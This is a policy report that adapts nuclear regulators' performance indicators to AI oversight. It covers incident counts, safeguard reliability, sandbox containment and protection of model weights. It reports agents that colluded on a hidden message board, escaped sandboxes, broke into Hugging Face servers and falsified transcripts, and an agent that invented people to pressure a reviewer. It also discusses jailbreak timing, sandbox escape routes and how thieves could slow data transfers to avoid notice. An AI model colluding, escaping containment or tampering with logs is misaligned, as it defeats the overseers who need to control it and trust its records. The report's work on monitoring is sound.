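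An overseer could require developers to rerun their old logs through the new monitor whenever they improve their monitoring. In the invented case, a monitor that catches 70% of incidents would find 70 in the first quarter's logs, and comparing 70 with 42 gives the correct fall of 40%. OpenAI did something like this after the break-in, when it reviewed millions of past runs with better methods and found more cheating than it had known about.

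Recounting works only if the logs exist and are accurate. Some business customers use services that keep no record of their conversations. Agents may also tamper with the logs. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a study of the break-in, found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. METR saw no agent erase its past record, but couldn't rule that out. Even perfect logs would only make one developer's quarters comparable with each other, and developers with different monitors would still be hard to compare.

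Another partial check on the count is to record who noticed each incident first. A developer that often learns of incidents from the victims is probably missing many others.

The NRC now generally reserves fines for offenses such as willfully misreporting required information or retaliating against workers who raise safety concerns. This approach suits AI incidents because a high count may come from honest searching. An overseer could respond to a high count with an inspection and punish only concealment. METR similarly acknowledged that a harsh report from its own study might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in.

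### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI began a round of security tests with tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. According to METR, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. They were mainly looking for clues to how the tests were scored.

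OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator control of one group of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused an account at another company and someone else's application. OpenAI says that none of its own customers' data was affected.

OpenAI had several earlier signs. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 an alert led responders to one of the security tests, but the staff on call told them they didn't need to stop it. A week later, agents overloaded an internal service until it failed, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The company shut the service down, closed the gaps it had found and resumed testing on July 7.

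The break-in took place from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face announced it on July 16, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI connected the break-in to its agents only on July 20, while following up an alert about its systems.

Detection failed partly because people saw the signs but didn't recognize them. An agent that got onto the internet without permission in May meets the definition of an incident, but OpenAI probably wouldn't have put it in a quarterly report. Even in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. A reporting rule would have to specify who decides whether an alert is an incident and how soon they must decide.

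#### One event or 700?

There is a case for counting 700. METR describes agents that recognized the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway. Each could have declined, so anyone studying the model's tendencies would want to know how many joined.

Under the rule that linked steps count once, the break-in is a single incident, because the 700 agents did not fail independently. They read the same message board, and one agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. Counting 700 incidents would also make one weekend outweigh all the other incidents in that year's total.

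Besides counting the incident, the record should give the number of agents, the outside organizations affected, the most serious access the agents gained and the time until discovery. A total alone can hide an increase in severity. OpenAI found that over one training run of the model mainly responsible for the incident, the overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed roughly flat, while the more serious kind, such as sharing data they weren't supposed to share, rose sharply.

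It's also hard to say where an incident ends. One possible rule is that it ends when the developer contains it. The message-passing from May and the takeover of the internal service in June would then arguably form one incident, which ended on July 5, and the break-in would be another. On July 19, agents using a different unreleased model took control of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI treats this activity as separate from the chain that led to Hugging Face, but the agents used digital keys left over from the earlier activity, so the containment rule would make it part of the same incident as the break-in. That makes two incidents, though someone else could defend a count of four. AI incidents would need a rulebook at least as detailed as the one for scrams.

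The AISI case has an exact denominator because the institute ran one security challenge 122 times across seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, and AISI catalogued 19 such actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who reviewed it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm.

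AISI declared one incident. The rate per 100 runs is 0.8 if we count incidents, 8.2 if we count runs that went wrong, and 15.6 if we count actions. AISI considers the 19 actions connected, and most of them part of one sustained effort by one agent, which supports the lowest figure. Counting runs is still useful because it shows a difference between models that is worth investigating. Nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 went wrong (21%), compared with one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). This isn't a fair measure of the two models, though, because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

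Outsiders can check such counts, but doing so takes a lot of work and money. Three investigators for METR spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied. The company first gave them about 285 transcripts, and a broader search later brought the total to about 1,300. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. An overseer could not do this for every incident each quarter but could check a sample.

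### Grades by risk domain

The table applies the six tests to agent incidents and to the three kinds of misuse.

| Test | Agent incidents | Biological misuse | Cyber misuse | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same job | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Rate | Per agent-hour | Per conversation | Per conversation | No agreed event |
| Quarterly reading | Yes, if small incidents count | Probably | Yes | No |
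| Self-revealing | No | No | Sometimes, when a victim notices | No |
| Known risk | No | No | No | No |
| Outside check | Possible but costly | Only with the developer's records | Partly, through victims | No |
| **Grade** | **Partial** | **Partial** | **Partial** | **None** |

Anthropic's publications on misuse are detailed but were never meant to supply rates. Anthropic chose the cases in its September 2026 collection because they were notable, and warns that they aren't typical. According to its *Threat Intelligence* page, its leads come from detection tools, an enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. A partner's tip can therefore raise the count as easily as a change in user behavior.

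In biology, it is hard to decide what counts as an attempt. Anthropic describes five cases of researchers whose work could support biological weapons, but doesn't assert that any of them intended harm. The same experiments could lead to a vaccine or a painkiller. A count of blocked requests would be easy to compile but would miss some of this work, because the filter let most or all of it through in three of the five cases. Two of those three involved toxins the filter wasn't designed to cover. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, so the number of attempts could be 35 or a small fraction of that, depending on the definition.

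A falling count can also mislead. In one of the five cases, a platform serving dozens of researchers began using more permissive models for questions that Claude, Anthropic's model, would refuse. Anthropic would then see fewer attempts, even though they continued on other models. An overseer would need figures from several developers to notice the shift.

Cyber misuse is somewhat easier to count, since breaking into a computer system without permission is usually wrong whatever the motive. Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It chose these from a larger set of bans because it had enough detail on the attackers' techniques, so 832 can't be used as the numerator of a rate. The accounts also vary widely in importance. In the September collection, one espionage group targeted more than 20 organizations, while one criminal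 breach of a software provider exposed data from about 200 of its customers.

Cyberattacks leave evidence outside the developer's logs. Victims find intruders in their systems, and security companies investigate. In July 2026, Microsoft published its own account of a technique the espionage group used. An overseer can compare such reports with a developer's figures, but a victim usually can't tell which model the attacker used, or whether the attacker used one at all.

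### Whether manipulation has a countable event

Harmful manipulation means using AI to change what people believe or do by deception or pressure. One could count several things, but the cases in the Anthropic collection show the problem with each.

Counting accounts gives the operator in Bangladesh a score of 29 and a Turkish company that sold election manipulation in Malaysia a score of one, although the company used that one Claude account to run about a thousand fake social media accounts. Counting output gives the Bangladeshi operation at least 1,500 headlines and 300 invented stories, but Anthropic found no evidence that they reached a wider audience. Counting views is no better, because the Malaysian operation's own dashboard recorded millions for one politician, but Anthropic couldn't verify the figures, and the operation's business was generating artificial views. By contrast, four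 people producing material for Russian state media already had an audience. One post matching their material had about 2,000 views and other material aired, but Anthropic couldn't tell how much of the outlets' total output had involved its model.

Anthropic grades some of these operations on the Breakout Scale, which rates how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. It put the Malaysian operation in Category Two because it found no sign of spread into real communities. It put the Bangladeshi one in Category Three, though it found no evidence of a wider audience there either. The descriptions don't make clear why the grades differ, though there may be a good reason, and an overseer couldn't base a threshold on the difference.

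None of these figures measures the harm itself, which is whether anyone changed their mind. A request for help with a pathogen has a recognizable subject, but a request to polish a news article or write a political post looks the same whether it comes from an honest campaigner or a propagandist using a false name. Whether it is manipulation depends on who publishes the text, under what identity and with what effect, and almost all of that happens outside the conversation.

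The model itself might also manipulate the person using it, for instance by flattering someone into a bad decision. This may leave no event to count, because a person who has been successfully manipulated has no reason to complain. Researchers can test a model's persuasiveness in experiments, but those evaluate its capability and don't count how often it manipulates users.

The grade for manipulation is therefore "none". Developers can count the operations they shut down, and should publish the cases, but the count depends mostly on how many investigators they employ.

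## Mitigating systems: whether safeguards work when needed

An emergency generator can go years without a real emergency, so its owner can't judge it by its record in accidents. The NRC measures two kinds of failure in such equipment, being out of service and not working when called on, and adds them together. An AI company's filters and monitors check traffic all day, but they can fail in the same ways. They may be out of service when someone makes a dangerous request, or they may be running and miss it.

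### How the NRC scores standby equipment

The five indexes in the table of public indicators share one formula, the Mitigating Systems Performance Index (MSPI):

*MSPI = unavailability index + unreliability index*

The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (seventh revision, 2013) defines unavailability as the share of the reactor's operating hours, over the past 12 quarters, that equipment spent out of service for maintenance or testing. It defines unreliability as the estimated chance that the equipment would fail to do its job through a 24-hour run when needed.

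The plant compares each figure with an industry baseline and converts the difference into risk, using weights from its own computer model of accidents. As the NRC's *Mitigating System Performance Index (MSPI)*, a training module, explains, the weights are specific to the plant. An hour without a pump is more dangerous at a plant with one spare than at a plant with three. For one piece of equipment, the calculation is:

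*unavailability index = core damage frequency × (importance ÷ expected unavailability) × (actual unavailability − baseline unavailability)*

Importance is the share of the estimated core damage frequency that involves this equipment being out of service. Expected unavailability is the value in the plant's risk model. The unreliability index has the same form but uses chances of failure instead of time out of service.

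A hypothetical plant has a core damage frequency of 0.00002 a year. Generator outages contribute to 5% of that, and in the risk model the generator is out 1% of the time. It was actually out 1.8% of the time, 0.6 percentage points above the 1.2% baseline. The unavailability index is therefore 0.00002 × (0.05 ÷ 0.01) × 0.006, or 0.0000006. If the unreliability index is 0.0000007, the total is 0.0000013.

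That total makes the system White because it is above the NRC's first threshold, an added risk of one in a million a year. Neither half of the sum would have exceeded it alone. The extra time out of service was only about 126 hours over three years, assuming the reactor ran for 7,000 hours a year.

The guideline also limits how many times each component can fail, regardless of the risk estimate. The limit depends on how often the component starts and how long it runs, and exceeding it turns the whole system White. A plant gets no credit for a backup that the index doesn't monitor, and NEI doesn't allow anyone to challenge the result with a more accurate risk calculation.

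The NRC adopted the MSPI in April 2006 to replace an indicator that tracked only unavailability. According to the NRC's *Independent Verification of the Mitigating Systems Performance Index (MSPI) Results*, the older indicator's thresholds ignored differences in risk. It could also count one breakdown several times, because a failed support system made every system that relied on it unavailable. NEI, an industry group, has since submitted a paper recommending eliminating the MSPI as well, according to Benney's *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bi-Monthly Public Meeting* (2026). The ROP Task Force's *FAQ/Whitepaper Log* (2026) listed the proposal as under review on April 23.

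### The equivalent for AI safeguards

The table applies the same distinction to four AI safeguards. The definitions are original.

| Safeguard | Available | Works on demand | Logs can show | Only a test can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | Every request and answer passes through a running filter | The filter blocks what the developer's rules forbid | Uptime, share of traffic covered, delay | Share of forbidden requests that get through |
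| Monitoring of agents | The monitor receives every action, and someone is on duty to read its alerts | It flags a harmful step in time for someone to stop it | Share of agent-hours covered, time from alert to review | Share of harmful steps it misses |
| Account bans | Staff or software can act on a flagged account at any hour | The person loses access and stays out | Time from flag to ban, size of the backlog | How easily a banned person gets back in |
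| Stopping a model | Someone with authority is on duty, and the controls reach every running copy | Every copy stops within a set time and stays stopped | Hours with someone on duty, share of copies connected | Whether a full stop works, and how long it takes |

Uptime is the easiest figure to collect, but it can be badly misleading because it leaves out traffic that the safeguard doesn't cover. Suppose a filter is down for two hours in a quarter, which gives it 99.9% uptime, and misses 2% of dangerous requests in tests. Suppose also that 5% of the developer's traffic comes from business customers who have arranged to do without the filter. If dangerous requests are spread evenly over the traffic, about 5.1% are never checked by a working filter and another 1.9% get past it, so 7% go through in all, most of them from the exempt customers.

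An overseer should therefore ask what share of traffic monitoring covers, and ask for the same figure for internal deployment. In the AISI case, the general security monitoring may have run all quarter, but no purpose-built monitor covered the test.

The reactor rules define failure sensibly for monitors. NEI doesn't count a valve as failed if it opens more slowly than an engineering standard requires but still soon enough to do its job in the risk model. Likewise, an agent monitor could still work if it took ten minutes to flag a step that takes effect only after human approval. That delay would be a failure if the agent could delete a database in one minute.

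Stopping a model depends on people as well as equipment. After the June 27 alert, OpenAI's on-call staff decided to let a security test continue. A log might have shown that the control worked and that someone was on duty, but it would not have shown that this decision was the failure.

### What a test result is worth

Plants test a diesel generator by starting it. AI developers can similarly test a filter by sending it forbidden requests, or test a monitor by planting harmful steps in an agent's record to see whether the monitor flags them. They can also run far more tests than a plant can, because software can send tens of thousands of requests quickly. If a filter blocks all of 300 test requests, a standard statistical rule puts its true miss rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Showing a miss rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 requests without a miss.

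However, this confidence applies only to requests like those in the test. A developer that trains its filter on the test questions will score well without learning much about how the filter handles other requests, so the overseer should write some of the questions and keep them secret. Planted harmful steps have another weakness, because a model working against its developer may behave differently when it suspects a test.

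AI safeguards also need a different rule for when a failure begins. In the MSPI, a faulty generator counts as unavailable only once someone discovers the fault. Frequent testing keeps the undetected period short. A weakness in an AI filter may have existed since the model's release, but under the reactor rule the filter would count as fully available until a tester found the weakness. The developer could correct this by running the newly found attack against earlier versions of the filter to find out how long the weakness had existed.

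### How long experts need to defeat safeguards

AISI's red team, a group that plays the part of attackers, measures how long it takes to get past a model's safeguards. Davies (2025), who leads the team, says in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that it looks for *universal jailbreaks*, which get a model to help reliably through the many exchanges that a harmful project needs. According to Davies, getting a model to make one offensive remark doesn't count as success.

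The team defeated every system it tested, so a pass-or-fail score would not show an overseer which developer was doing better. The time required varied widely, and for some models it rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, which is probably the same comparison. The report limits the finding to certain kinds of malicious request.

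That limit is important because developers don't protect everything equally. In Davies's figures, getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours, while getting other harmful content took 10 minutes. An average over all subjects would describe neither, so each risk domain needs its own figure. More recently, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the team had got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. That is much longer than 10 minutes, but one result on one product can't establish that cyber safeguards have improved across the industry.

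Time to defeat has an advantage over capability scores because it mostly measures what the developer has done, as a performance indicator should. Davies found that a model's results on capability benchmarks explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks, and attributes the improvements to engineering work on safeguards. Testing laboratories rate safes similarly, by how many minutes they resist a skilled person with tools.

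A safeguard's test result can go out of date faster than a safe's rating, because attacks on AI improve faster than drills do. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A safeguard that had resisted experts for seven hours could now resist for less time, even if its developer has changed nothing. The lower figure is the right one for an overseer, since attackers can use the new tools too. But a comparison between two developers is fair only if the same team tests both in the same period with the same tools.

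The figure is also the time to the first success. Seven hours of skilled work is a substantial obstacle for one person, but anyone who receives the finished method may need only minutes to use it.

### Random failures and deliberate attacks

The Mitigating Systems Performance Index (MSPI) treats equipment failures as chance events with a stable rate. Attackers on AI systems choose their requests, learn from refusals and tell each other what works, so a safeguard's miss rate on one set of requests may not predict much about its miss rate on the next set. This is the most serious reason to doubt that the reactor method can be applied to AI safeguards.

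If a filter misses 1 dangerous request in 100 at random, a person who simply keeps trying has a 63% chance of getting at least one through in 100 attempts. A developer that bans accounts after ten attempts cuts that chance to about 10%. Someone with 29 accounts, as many as the fake-news operator in Bangladesh had, would get 290 attempts and a 95% chance. The filter's miss rate is therefore of little use unless we also know how well the bans work.

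Shared knowledge of how to bypass a filter is worse. Suppose a developer receives a million dangerous requests in a quarter and its filter misses 1% of them, or 10,000. If someone then publishes a method that always works and 5% of the requests use it, the filter misses those 50,000 plus 1% of the rest, or 9,500. The true miss rate rises to nearly 6%, while the filter's score on last quarter's test questions stays the same.

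#### Two safeguards with the same weakness

Developers usually answer that they have several layers of defense. How much a second layer helps depends on whether it fails on the same cases as the first:

*chance that both miss = chance that the first misses × chance that the second misses what the first missed*

If two safeguards each miss 1 in 100 dangerous requests and their failures are independent, 1 request in 10,000 gets past both (0.01 × 0.01). But if half of the requests that get past the first also get past the second, 1 in 200 gets past both (0.01 × 0.5). Out of a million dangerous requests, 5,000 would then get through instead of 100.

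The second safeguard in that example has the same individual score in both cases, so testing the two safeguards separately would not reveal the problem. Improving the first filter until it missed only 1 in 200 would reduce the joint miss rate to 1 in 400, if the overlap stayed the same. Instead replacing the second with a different kind of safeguard that missed only 5% of what the first missed would reduce the joint rate to 1 in 2,000. Two filters that the same team trained on the same examples are likely to overlap heavily, while a filter and a check on the customer's identity probably overlap less.

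Reactors have this trouble too. Two generators may fail together because they burn the same contaminated fuel or because one mechanic made the same mistake on both. During the MSPI pilot, the NRC's *Mitigating System Performance Index* (2002) left inspectors to assess such common-cause failures and cases where several components failed at once. Its August draft also left them any condition that routine tests couldn't discover. By 2013 the guideline included standard adjustments for common causes. So nuclear engineers didn't assume that failures were independent, but they had a history of equipment failures from which to estimate how often failures would overlap.

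AI developers can measure the overlap between two safeguards' failures directly by taking every attack that beat the first safeguard and trying it on the second alone. If 100 out of 200 succeeded, the overlap would be about half, give or take seven percentage points. This needs far fewer tests than waiting for both safeguards to fail together. The estimate doesn't cover attacks that nobody has found yet.

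Because attackers deliberately search for inputs that a filter misses, its average miss rate can't be read as the probability of an accident. This problem affects the other measures much less. Traffic that no filter covers is exposed regardless of what attackers know, and time to defeat already measures how hard a deliberate search is. An overseer could also track how long a developer takes to block an attack after learning of it, since this is the part of a weakness's duration that the developer controls most directly.

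### Counting broken safeguards

The NRC has a second, cruder measure of mitigating systems that may suit AI better than the MSPI. It counts *safety system functional failures*, which are events or conditions that prevented, or could have prevented, a safety function. Many involve no actual breakdown. According to NEI's guideline, the count can't be assigned a level of risk because the systems it covers vary so much in importance, but it may be an early sign of bigger equipment problems.

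An AI version would count any weakness that could have disabled an entire safeguard for a risk domain. A universal jailbreak or a software update that accidentally switched off a monitor would count, but a single request that got past a safeguard would not.

Two of the reactor counting rules would be especially useful here. If staff investigate one failure and find others, the plant counts only the first, even when the causes differ. This rule doesn't penalize the owner for looking further, an incentive that counts of agent incidents lack. And if a plant tries to fix a known problem, declares the system fit for use and later discovers that the fix never worked, the failures count separately. If OpenAI's repairs shortly before the Hugging Face break-in left the original weakness in place, a similar rule would add a second failure to OpenAI's record.

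The count would still depend on how hard people searched. An outside team could correct for much of that by spending the same number of hours on each developer every quarter and reporting failures found per 100 hours of testing. A careful developer's own discoveries wouldn't enter the figure, so it would gain nothing by searching less. Davies's team already works with most frontier developers, though a fixed quarterly schedule would take more people.

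### Grading the cornerstone

| Test | Share of activity covered | Share of test cases missed | Failures found by outside experts | Stopping a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same job | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rate | Per request or agent-hour | Per test case | Per 100 hours of testing | Per test |
| Quarterly reading | Yes | Yes | Yes, at a cost | Yes |
| Self-revealing | Mostly, if separate software keeps the log | No | No | No |
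| Known risk | No | No | No | No |
| Outside check | Partly, through test accounts | Yes, if the overseer writes the cases | Yes | Yes, by watching a test |
| **Grade** | **Partial** | **Partial** | **Partial** | **Partial** |

Account bans are the hardest of the four safeguards to measure. The time from flag to ban is rated "partial", but a developer can't count the banned people who came back unnoticed. Testers can try to return after a ban, which would at least show how hard returning is.

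The cornerstone as a whole is rated partial, as is the MSPI. The MSPI passes the known-risk test, however, because every plant has a model that converts generator outages into core damage frequency. No AI developer has an equivalent model for estimating the risk added by an hour without a filter, so nobody can add up a filter's outages and a monitor's misses on a common risk scale, and thresholds would need another basis.

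These are still better partial indicators than counts of misuse attempts, because an overseer can test a safeguard at any time without waiting for an attacker. Coverage should come first, because developers should be able to compile it from ordinary system logs and because an attacker who finds an uncovered route doesn't have to spend seven hours or use a jailbreak.

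## Barrier integrity and security: containment and model theft

A barrier only has to stay intact, while filters and monitors have to react when something goes wrong. The NRC judges two of a reactor's three barriers by how much leaks through them in normal operation. AI developers put barriers around their agents, their riskiest functions and their model weights, but few of these barriers leak slightly before they fail. This section covers the barrier and security cornerstones together because model weights need both a barrier and protection from attackers.

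### What the two reactor figures measure

Both barrier indicators compare the worst reading of the month with a limit in the plant's license:

*indicator value = highest monthly reading ÷ license limit × 100%*

The cladding reading is the radioactivity of the cooling water, in microcuries per gram of equivalent iodine-131. The coolant system reading is "identified" leakage, meaning leakage from a source the staff know about. If a hypothetical plant is allowed to leak up to 10 gallons a minute and its worst reading is 3, it scores 30% and is Green. It would turn White above 5 gallons a minute and Yellow above 10.

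Neither indicator has a Red threshold, because a plant that exceeds its license limit soon has to shut down anyway. The NRC says the thresholds are only indirectly linked to risk, and that plants usually run so far below the limits that even a White is rare. Adopting the indicators took little extra work because plants' licenses already required them to collect the figures.

Leakage from the containment building was harder to measure. The NRC dropped its leakage indicator partly because plants could get meaningful data only during outages and didn't all record the same thing. Some recorded leakage at the start of a test ("as found"), while others recorded only what remained after repairs ("as left"). Inspectors now review leak tests of the containment's valves instead.

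### The environment around an agent

Developers often run agents in a *sandbox*, a computing environment that can connect to the outside only in ways its operators allow. Of the three reactor barriers, a sandbox most resembles the containment, the one without an indicator. Pressurized water leaks through any crack, so coolant measurements reveal damage without anyone having to cause a leak. A gap in a sandbox, however, doesn't show up in any measurement until an agent goes through it. In May 2026, weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's staff noticed an agent that had gone through such a gap and was already on the internet.

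Testers therefore have to look for the gaps. They can run a program that tries every known way out of the sandbox, such as unapproved web addresses, leftover passwords and services shared with other machines. Unlike a test of an agent's behavior, this doesn't depend on whether a model suspects that it is being watched, because the program only checks whether the network blocks each connection.

Suppose the program tries 200 routes and finds 6 open. The developer closes them and runs the program again. The as-found figure is 3% and the as-left figure is zero, so if developers can choose which to report, their results will be as hard to compare as the plants' were. The as-found figure is the useful one because it describes the sandbox the agents were working in. The overseer should also supply the list of routes and pick the day, or a developer could close open routes before the test.

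A fixed list covers only the routes someone has thought of. The developer's strongest model may find others, so testers should also tell that model to break out, under close supervision, and record how often it succeeds. This score could get worse with each new model even if the developer left the barrier unchanged. That would be unfair in most performance indicators, but it is appropriate here because the barrier has to be strong enough to contain each new model.

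An overseer could also count the connections that a developer deliberately allows, which roughly correspond to identified leakage. The count is easy to compile, and a steady rise may mean that staff keep making exceptions to get their work done. But it is crude, because one connection to a powerful internal service can be more dangerous than fifty to a document library. There is also no license limit to compare any of these readings with.

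### Limits on who can use a model

Access controls are the barrier against misuse. A developer may reserve its riskiest functions, such as detailed help with finding flaws in software, for customers whose identity and purpose it has checked. It can report the share of accounts with these functions that passed the check. An overseer can test the check by applying under false credentials. If 3 of 50 false applicants are approved, the check's failure rate is 6%.

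Both figures describe the account holder, who may not be the person typing. The account in Anthropic's case relayed requests for more than a dozen unrelated customers, but it would count as one account and could pass the check if its owner had genuine documents. Access limits therefore get a partial grade, and an overseer should read these figures alongside account monitoring results.

### When a developer publishes the weights

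Publishing a model's weights permanently removes the barriers around it and makes theft unnecessary. Further training can then weaken even the refusals built into the model.

Giving a developer that publishes its models a Green for having no thefts would be misleading. Under NEI's 2013 guideline, a reactor plant with fewer than 2,400 hours of operation in the past four quarters gets "N/A" for its scram rate, because a small denominator can distort it. A published model should likewise get "N/A" for theft and access limits. Oversight would then concentrate on the decision to publish, since that is the last point at which anyone can stop the release. The developer's unreleased models and the sandboxes in which it runs its own agents would still need protection.

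Published models also affect how much harm the theft of another company's model could do to the public. Stealing a secret model adds little danger if anyone can already download one that is nearly as capable, but it could add a great deal if the secret model is far ahead. Theft protection should therefore be strictest for the models that are furthest ahead of anything public, and an overseer would need capability evaluations to identify them.

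### A theft that leaves nothing missing

An inventory can reveal that fuel has been stolen, but not that weights have been copied. A developer should still list every authorized copy of its weights, including those in backups and at cloud companies, because a thief could steal the weights from any of them.

A developer that has never discovered a theft may have excellent security or poor detection. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research organization RAND, also observes that AI offers few precedents showing how a security lapse at a private firm could seriously harm society. An overseer therefore has to rely on proxies, which measure how hard a theft would be or how quickly the developer would notice one.

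#### People with access

The number of people who can reach the weights is easy to get from access records. If each person had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance per year of selling or losing their access, a developer with 500 such people would face a 39% chance of at least one breach a year, compared with 5% for a developer with 50. The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented to illustrate how the risk grows with the number of people.

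The number is also easy to manipulate. A developer can cut its official list to 50 while hundreds of administrators keep the power to add themselves to it. The overseer should count everyone who could obtain access without a second person's approval. Even this count would not cover outside attackers, who may get in through a software flaw without using anyone's account.

#### Data leaving the building

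Model weights are large files, and this gives the defender some time. A developer can limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold them. The useful figure is the *exit time*:

*exit time = size of the weights ÷ fastest rate at which data can leave*

A terabyte is a million megabytes. At one megabyte a second, it takes a million seconds to leave, or about 11.6 days. The exit time changes quickly with the thief's methods, though:

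| Case | Exit time |
|---|---|
| One terabyte through one exit at 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days |
| The thief first compresses the weights to a quarter of their size | 2.9 days |
| Ten exits, each with its own limit of 1 megabyte a second | 28 hours |
| Compressed weights through ten exits | 7 hours |
| One exit, but the thief uses only a tenth of the limit to avoid notice | 116 days |

A thief can compress the model file by storing each number less precisely, though this usually makes the model worse. The limit on outgoing data must apply to the total across all network exits, and it does not stop someone from walking out with a storage drive.

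The volume of outgoing data is a poor indicator of theft by itself, because a busy service legitimately sends out a lot of data. The hypothetical large developer with 400 million conversations a quarter would send about 4 terabytes of text if each conversation came to 10 kilobytes, or roughly half a megabyte a second. A thief who increased that traffic by a tenth would have a terabyte in about seven and a half months, and the rise could easily pass for business growth.

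#### Time to detect a staged intrusion

An exit time of 11.6 days is only useful if the developer notices the theft within that time. An overseer can test this by hiring a team to break in and copy out a dummy file as large as the weights. If the alarm comes after three days, a thief sending data at the full rate limit has about a quarter of the file. A thief who compressed the file first would have finished shortly before the alarm.

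The average time to detection can make a developer's security look better than it is, because it leaves out thefts that were never detected. Suppose a developer detects three of five staged thefts, after one, two and three days, and misses the other two. The average is two days. The share of thefts stopped in time is a better measure because it counts all five. It is three out of five if the exit time is 11.6 days and two out of five if it is 2.9 days. A theft should count as stopped only if staff cut off the transfer, since detection alone does not protect the weights.

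Staged thefts are the best of the proxies because they test people, alarms and limits together, but they are expensive, so there will be few of them. A developer that stops one every quarter for three years has a record of 12 out of 12, which is still consistent with failing about one time in five. The tests should begin from different positions, including that of a trusted employee, because insiders have the easiest route. Confidential reports from staff may reveal some insiders whom the alarms miss.

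### Copying a model through its answers

Someone without access to a model's weights may still be able to copy many of its abilities through *distillation*, which involves sending the model many questions and using the answers to train their own model. The copy is usually less capable than the original, but its owner decides which safeguards it has.

Limits on outgoing data don't help here. A million answers of 1,000 words each come to only about 6 gigabytes, and they leave through the developer's normal service. Spread over 1,000 accounts and a 90-day quarter, that is about 11 answers per account per day, fewer than many ordinary customers would request.

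A campaign to copy a model by collecting its answers may be visible only when someone compares accounts. Hundreds of accounts might ask similar questions in the same order or pay from related sources. Researchers who test models do some of the same things, so a count of suspected campaigns would depend on how hard the developer looks and how it judges what it finds. An overseer could instead run its own campaign through ordinary accounts and record how many answers it collects before the developer blocks it. This would measure the developer's defenses, but not how much real copying takes place.

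### How the NRC judges security

Nuclear regulators have also struggled to express security in numbers. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes only one performance indicator in the security cornerstone, which tracks the availability of intrusion detection systems. Results are secret, but NEI's 2013 guideline set the indicator's White threshold at 0.080, with no Yellow or Red threshold. The indicator shows whether a plant maintains its alarms but gives little indication of whether the guards could stop an attack.

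The closest nuclear counterparts to an AI developer guarding its model weights are two fuel facilities, in Virginia and Tennessee, that must protect highly enriched uranium from theft as well as sabotage. The NRC has no performance indicators for these facilities and relies instead on inspections, material accounting and mock attacks.

Even inspection results are hard to interpret. Security findings across the plants and fuel facilities fell by 48% in 2025, although the number of inspections fell by only 10%. The NRC attributes much of the decrease to fewer problems in areas such as cybersecurity and access control, but also to changes in its own approach. From June 2025, it told inspectors to examine only the minimum number of items unless a plant was performing badly. Fewer findings may therefore mean better security or less searching, and the same ambiguity applies to reports of AI incidents.

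Cybersecurity inspections accounted for 41 of the 61 security findings at power plants, but only 26 of the 285 inspection procedures completed. That is about 20 times as many findings per procedure as in the other security areas. The NRC expects the number of cybersecurity findings to fall as the plants' programs mature. Still, cybersecurity is the part of nuclear security most relevant to model theft, and the findings show that even experienced operators with armed guards can have trouble with it.

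#### Mock attacks

The NRC's most realistic security test is the *force-on-force* exercise. Inspectors and advisers from US special operations forces first study the site, rehearse attacks on a model of it and look for weak points in the defenses. A mock adversary force then attacks with simulated weapons, while the regular guards continue to protect the plant from real threats. At a power plant, the attackers try to reach enough safety equipment to seriously damage the fuel, and at a fuel facility they may also try to steal nuclear material.

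Inspectors ran 33 exercises in 2025 and judged 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective. In a marginal exercise, the attackers destroy some but not all of the equipment they need to destroy. The failure rate was about 6%, but with so few exercises the underlying rate could be from about 1% to 20%. Each of the eight ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025 led only to a Green finding, so failing the most realistic test did not by itself move a plant out of the top column of the Action Matrix.

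The exercises appear to have exposed real weaknesses. By 1998, the NRC had tested 57 plants under an earlier program, and the attackers won at 27 of them (47%) even though the owners had strengthened their defenses beforehand, according to *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026). Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, puts the failure rate today at 5% to 10% of plants a year. The two rates aren't strictly comparable because the scenarios and the plants' defenses have both changed, but it is hard to explain the fall from 47% by those changes alone.

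#### The 2026 decision

In early April 2026, the Commission decided to stop running these exercises. Safford reports that after the current three-year cycle ends in 2028, the NRC will instead observe a single exercise that the plant conducts itself. The staff must send the Commission a transition plan by June 2028.

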